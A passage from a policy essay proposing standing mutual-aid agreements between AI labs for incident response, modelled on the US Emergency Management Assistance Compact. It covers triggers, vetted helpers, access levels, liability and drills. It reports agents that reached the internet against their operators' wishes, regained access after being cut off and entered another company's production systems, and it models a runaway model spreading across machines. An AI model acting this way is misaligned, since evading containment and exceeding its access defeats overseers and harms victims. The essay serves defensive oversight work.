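| The Future Society's recommendations | The need for thresholds, named leaders and drills | The thresholds themselves, and a contract |
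| Zhang and colleagues' vetted experts | Where helpers could come from | Someone to vet, pay and direct them |
| LawAI's reserve corps | Vetting, pay and training for government service | A way for a private company to call on the corps |

### What should trigger a call?

Gomez and colleagues designed their test as a series of questions:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing rule exclude it, as some do for military uses?
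3. Has a model helped with weapons of mass destruction, have its weights leaked, or has its developer lost control of it?
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that they should count together?
5. Has it caused severe harm of a recognised kind?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Could permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault others may share?

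A yes to the third question leads straight to an international response, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Otherwise, the answers determine whether to escalate, alert or discard. An alert means sharing information or offering support without a full international response. When Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten incidents, they escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

One of the two alerts concerned an autonomous agent, in a case classed as loss of control. Loss of control is supposed to cause immediate escalation, so it evidently needs a more exact definition before tired staff have to apply it at night.

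The test is also too strict for a lab that only wants to borrow two engineers, but its three results would suit a standing agreement well. A lab could handle minor incidents alone, put helpers on standby for an alert, and bring them in when it escalates.

A trigger works only if the people who must act on it can see that it has happened, as Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May without understanding what it meant. A rule about "loss of control" would have required them to interpret it. An agreement could instead list events that need little interpretation:

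- An agent has reached a network or account that its operators had closed to it.
- Staff have shut a model out of a system and it has got back in.
- Someone has copied model weights without permission, or the lab cannot rule it out.
- Another organisation reports an attack from the lab's servers.
- Several small incidents seem to have the same cause.

OpenAI's agents would have met the first condition in late May, when a team saw them reaching the internet without permission. They would have met the second by July 8, when they found a new route to the internet days after responders had cut them off. Either event could have justified an alert before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11.

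### Who may ask, and how

American states lend one another emergency crews under a law, the U.S. Congress' *Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (1996), that began with thirteen states. All fifty states, the District of Columbia and four territories now belong, according to the National Emergency Management Association's *EMAC FAQs for Auditors, Finance and Budget Officers, and Contractors* (2024).

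Each state names representatives who may ask for help or agree to send it. A representative can make a request by phone and has 30 days to confirm it in writing. The request must state what kind of help is needed, how many people and how much equipment, for how long, and where and when to meet. A lab's request could be just as short, such as asking for four people who can read agent transcripts to work at its office for three days, starting tonight.

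The governor must declare an emergency before help arrives. Labs shouldn't copy that rule, because a public declaration would alarm customers and investors, so executives would delay making one. It would be better to let the senior responder on duty call for basic help without asking the chief executive, who might be worried about the share price.

Victims should also be able to start the process, so that one call from a company in Hugging Face's position gets every member lab to check its records that day. The lab and its helpers should keep contact details and a communication channel outside the lab's network, in case the model is reading messages there.

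### A list of vetted helpers

LawAI proposes a National AI Reserve Corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. Members would keep their ordinary jobs, get security clearances in advance and serve the government for up to 130 days a year. The case for preparing early is strong, because even the government's expedited hiring usually takes three to six months. A top-level clearance can take more than a year, and many AI experts working in the United States can't get one because they are not citizens.

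The government can get help faster if it signs contracts before an incident. A new contract of the kind LawAI recommends takes several months or more to set up. Once it is in place, an agency can order work under it within weeks, but that would still be too slow for a fast incident. LawAI also suggests "zero-hour" contracts, under which experts go through checks in advance, stay available and bill only for the hours they work. A lab could use the same kind of contract, though it would probably also have to pay a retainer to be sure someone answers at the weekend.

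Rivals' employees are the hardest people to put on the list. Many own shares in their employer, and what they learn could affect the company's value. LawAI suggests "ethical walls" that keep such experts away from certain information and decisions. A lab could put nonprofit researchers and security firms first on its list and ask rivals mainly for knowledge that nobody else has. The lab should have at least two sources for each skill, since one may be dealing with the same fault.

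Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry in which each lab, cloud company and agency states what event would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The registry could reveal, for example, that three labs were all counting on the same cloud company for spare computing power. To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that participants could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

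### How much helpers may see

A standing agreement could define a few levels of access and name the person who approves each one. The following division is only a sketch:

| Level | What helpers receive | What they can do with it | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server addresses, account names and stolen passwords | Block the model elsewhere | Senior responder on duty |
| 2 | Logs and transcripts, in a workspace the lab controls | Work out what happened | Head of the response |
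| 3 | Use of the model on the lab's isolated machines | Test whether the fault recurs | Head of the response and head of security |
| 4 | Weights or training records, on the lab's premises | Look for the cause inside the model | Chief executive or a named deputy |

Helpers would normally start at the lowest level that lets them do the job. The lab might allow level 3, for example, if the helpers had studied the logs for two days and still could not explain the behaviour.

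Giving responders access helps only if the evidence they need exists. A talk listed by NIST (2026), the American standards institute, advises organisations to start recording prompts and a model's normal behaviour before an incident, so that responders can tell what has changed. Organisations should also keep an inventory of their models, training data and the tools their agents can use.

Confidentiality terms can be fairly simple at levels 1 and 2. Helpers use the material only for the response, label anything they pass on and delete their copies afterwards. At levels 3 and 4 they would take no copies, and rivals' engineers might agree not to work on similar projects for some months. The agreement must still let the lab and its helpers warn victims and make any report the law requires.

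### Who gives the orders?

Under the compact, state crews keep their own leaders, but the state that asked for help decides what the crews do. The same division of authority would work for a lab. The lab's head of response would set the tasks, and the visiting team's leader would decide how to do them safely and could refuse any that seemed dangerous or illegal.

The lab should stay in charge because it knows which machines run which services. But its executives may want an explanation that makes the company look careful. The 72-hour plan addresses this by separating diagnosis from decisions. Helpers could have the right to record disagreements in the incident log, where managers couldn't edit them. If they thought the lab was leaving the public in danger, they could take the matter to an authority named in the agreement.

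### Liability and payment between American states

If someone sues, the compact treats helpers as agents of the state that asked for them. Suppose a crew from Georgia damages a house while clearing a road in Florida. Georgia and its crew are not liable for anything they did in good faith, and the owner's claim would generally fall under the rules for Florida's own crews. Good faith doesn't cover wilful misconduct, gross negligence or recklessness.

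If a crew member is hurt, Georgia pays the same compensation as it would for an injury at home and cannot bill Florida for it. But Florida reimburses Georgia for the crew's work and for damaged equipment, unless Georgia chooses to cover those costs itself.

The two states sign a binding agreement for each mission that describes the help and estimates its cost. The crew can leave after a phone call, as long as the states finish the paperwork within 30 days. Florida must pay the agreed costs even if it never receives federal disaster money, as the National Emergency Management Association repeatedly reminds officials. If the states disagree about a bill, their emergency coordinators try to settle it first, then the heads of their emergency agencies, and finally the governors.

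States also put together standard teams and equipment before a disaster, which EMAC calls "Mission Ready Packages", so that a state in trouble can choose from known options. A lab's list could include a four-person team to read logs or a cluster of a stated size, each with a price.

AI labs could copy most of the payment terms, but they would need to add compensation for lost business, because a lab that lends thousands of chips may have to delay its own work. Liability would be harder to copy, because a lab has no equivalent of the legal protections that a state can extend to another state's crew. A lab can promise to pay claims against its helpers, but that promise may be worthless if the incident bankrupts the lab. Helpers would therefore want insurance too, unless Congress gave them immunity like that of oil spill responders.

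The compact also allows a state to hold back whatever it needs to protect itself. Labs would insist on the same right, which could badly weaken the arrangement. If two labs' models had the same fault, each lab would keep its engineers for itself just when the other needed them. A paid response firm with no models of its own would be more dependable in that case.

### Publishing the findings and ending the help

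A lab and its helpers should set rules in advance for what to publish, because they will find it hard to agree once they know how embarrassing the findings are. The 72-hour plan divides information by who needs it. The public learns whether the lab has paused the model, who is investigating and when to expect more. Officials and independent experts see much more, but only people working on a repair get details that would let someone repeat the attack.

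The agreement could also set a date for a first public account, perhaps 30 days after the call for help. The lab could remove trade secrets, but the helpers could tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions, as OpenAI allowed METR to do.

The arrangement also needs to cover how the help ends. Responders may not be sure they have found every copy of a model, so it makes sense to review the mission every few days rather than wait for certainty. When the responders leave, the lab closes their accounts and changes any passwords they used.

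A state can leave the compact by repealing its law and giving 30 days' notice, but it still owes whatever it agreed to before then. Labs should have a similar notice period, so that a member can't quit as soon as a rival asks for help.

### An illustrative calculation

In this example, with invented figures, a runaway model has taken over ten machines and the number doubles every 12 hours, so after *t* hours it controls 10 × 2^(*t*/12) machines. The lab could stop it alone in 72 hours. Outside helpers could stop it within 12 hours of starting work. They could start after 12 hours under a standing agreement, or after 48 hours if the lab had to negotiate a contract first.

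| | Incident ends after | Machines if the number doubles every 12 hours | Machines if it doubles every 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab alone | 72 hours | 640 | About 28 |
| Help with a new contract | 60 hours | 320 | About 24 |
| Help under a standing agreement | 24 hours | 40 | About 14 |

In the fast incident, the standing agreement saves 600 machines and the new contract saves 320. In the slow incident, the standing agreement saves only about 14 machines and the new contract saves only 4 or 5.

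A lab should call when the harm it expects to avoid is greater than the chance of a leak multiplied by the leak's cost, plus the cost of coordination. Suppose each compromised machine costs $50,000 to clean up, a leak of the lab's most valuable secrets would cost $500 million, and coordinating the helpers costs $200,000. The rule then gives the highest chance of a leak that the lab should accept:

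| Type of help | Harm avoided | Highest acceptable chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fast incident, standing agreement | $30 million | About 6% |
| Fast incident, new contract | $16 million | About 3% |
| Slow incident, standing agreement | About $700,000 | About 0.1% |
| Slow incident, new contract | About $225,000 | About 0.005% |

In the slow incident, even a small risk to the lab's secrets could outweigh the benefit of outside help. But the lab could give the helpers access only to logs. If a leak of logs would cost $5 million, help under the standing agreement would be worthwhile as long as the risk of a leak was below about 10%. The lab should therefore apply the rule separately to each level of access.

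At first the lab may not know how quickly the incident is growing. Even if the chance of fast growth is only one in ten, help under the standing agreement would avoid $3.6 million in harm on average. After 12 hours the lab would have a better idea, because the model would control 20 machines in the fast case and about 12 in the slow one. But waiting that long to call would double the final number of machines in the fast case, from 40 to 80. Putting helpers on standby while staff count machines would avoid most of that delay.

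The rule can also fail because the lab risks its own secrets to protect other people's machines. If victims bore nine-tenths of the clean-up costs, the lab would save only $3 million by calling for help in the fast incident. It would then refuse if calling carried a 1% chance of a leak, even though calling would avoid total harm worth almost six times the expected cost. This is a good reason to make some triggers compulsory instead of leaving every decision to the lab.

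The example assumes that the helpers are good at their job. If they needed 60 hours to learn the lab's systems, they would finish no sooner than the lab alone, even under the standing agreement. The example also fits some incidents badly, such as the theft of a model's weights, where the thief might do nothing for months and then cause all the damage at once.

### False alarms and dependence on helpers

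Early triggers will produce false alarms. With the same invented figures, one successful call in a fast incident would save enough to cover the coordination costs of 150 calls. That calculation leaves out the risk of a leak on each call, which is one reason to begin with limited access. It also leaves out the effects of repeated false alarms. Mengesha warns that they damage a system's credibility and lead to pressure to relax its standards. Engineers who have given up several weekends for false alarms may also stop answering calls.

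Standby would also help with false alarms, because most of them could end before anyone travelled. The requester should still pay for the helpers' time, so that it has some reason not to call too casually. But a fine for a mistaken call would discourage early requests, which the arrangement is meant to produce.

A lab might spend less on its own responders if it can call on outside help. Labs that prepare well would then subsidise those that don't. Members of the arrangement could require one another to keep a minimum team and to show in a yearly test that they can shut down their own models. Each lab needs such a team anyway, because outside responders can't find their way around its systems alone.

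### Practising the request

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expect the most likely cause to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

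This planning is mainly about politics. The companies expect public anger and new laws, and Curi reports that they are concentrating on educating members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi describes no exercise in which a lab practised asking a rival, an outside expert or a government for help. The companies may run such exercises privately, but preparing to explain a disaster to Congress does little to prepare them to stop one.

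Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion because their members rarely work together. LawAI suggests joint exercises about twice a year, perhaps alongside big AI conferences that many of the experts already attend. The compact covers exercises as well as real disasters, so state crews can practise under the same command rules they would follow in an emergency. An AI agreement should also cover exercises, because otherwise lawyers may stop outsiders from touching real systems during a drill.

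*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* gives countries credit for holding exercises with AI scenarios, but officials could earn that credit with an afternoon's discussion. *AI Security Priorities* calls for separate playbooks for the companies that build models, the companies that use them and regulators, so a useful drill would include all three.

A lab could run a drill on a Saturday night without warning the helpers. The responder on duty would phone for help, and the helpers would have to get through security, open the logs and find a fault that someone had planted. The organisers could also plant a false explanation to see whether the helpers challenged it. The most useful result would be the time from the phone call to the helpers' first correct finding. If that took two days, the lab would know that its 12-hour agreement didn't work.
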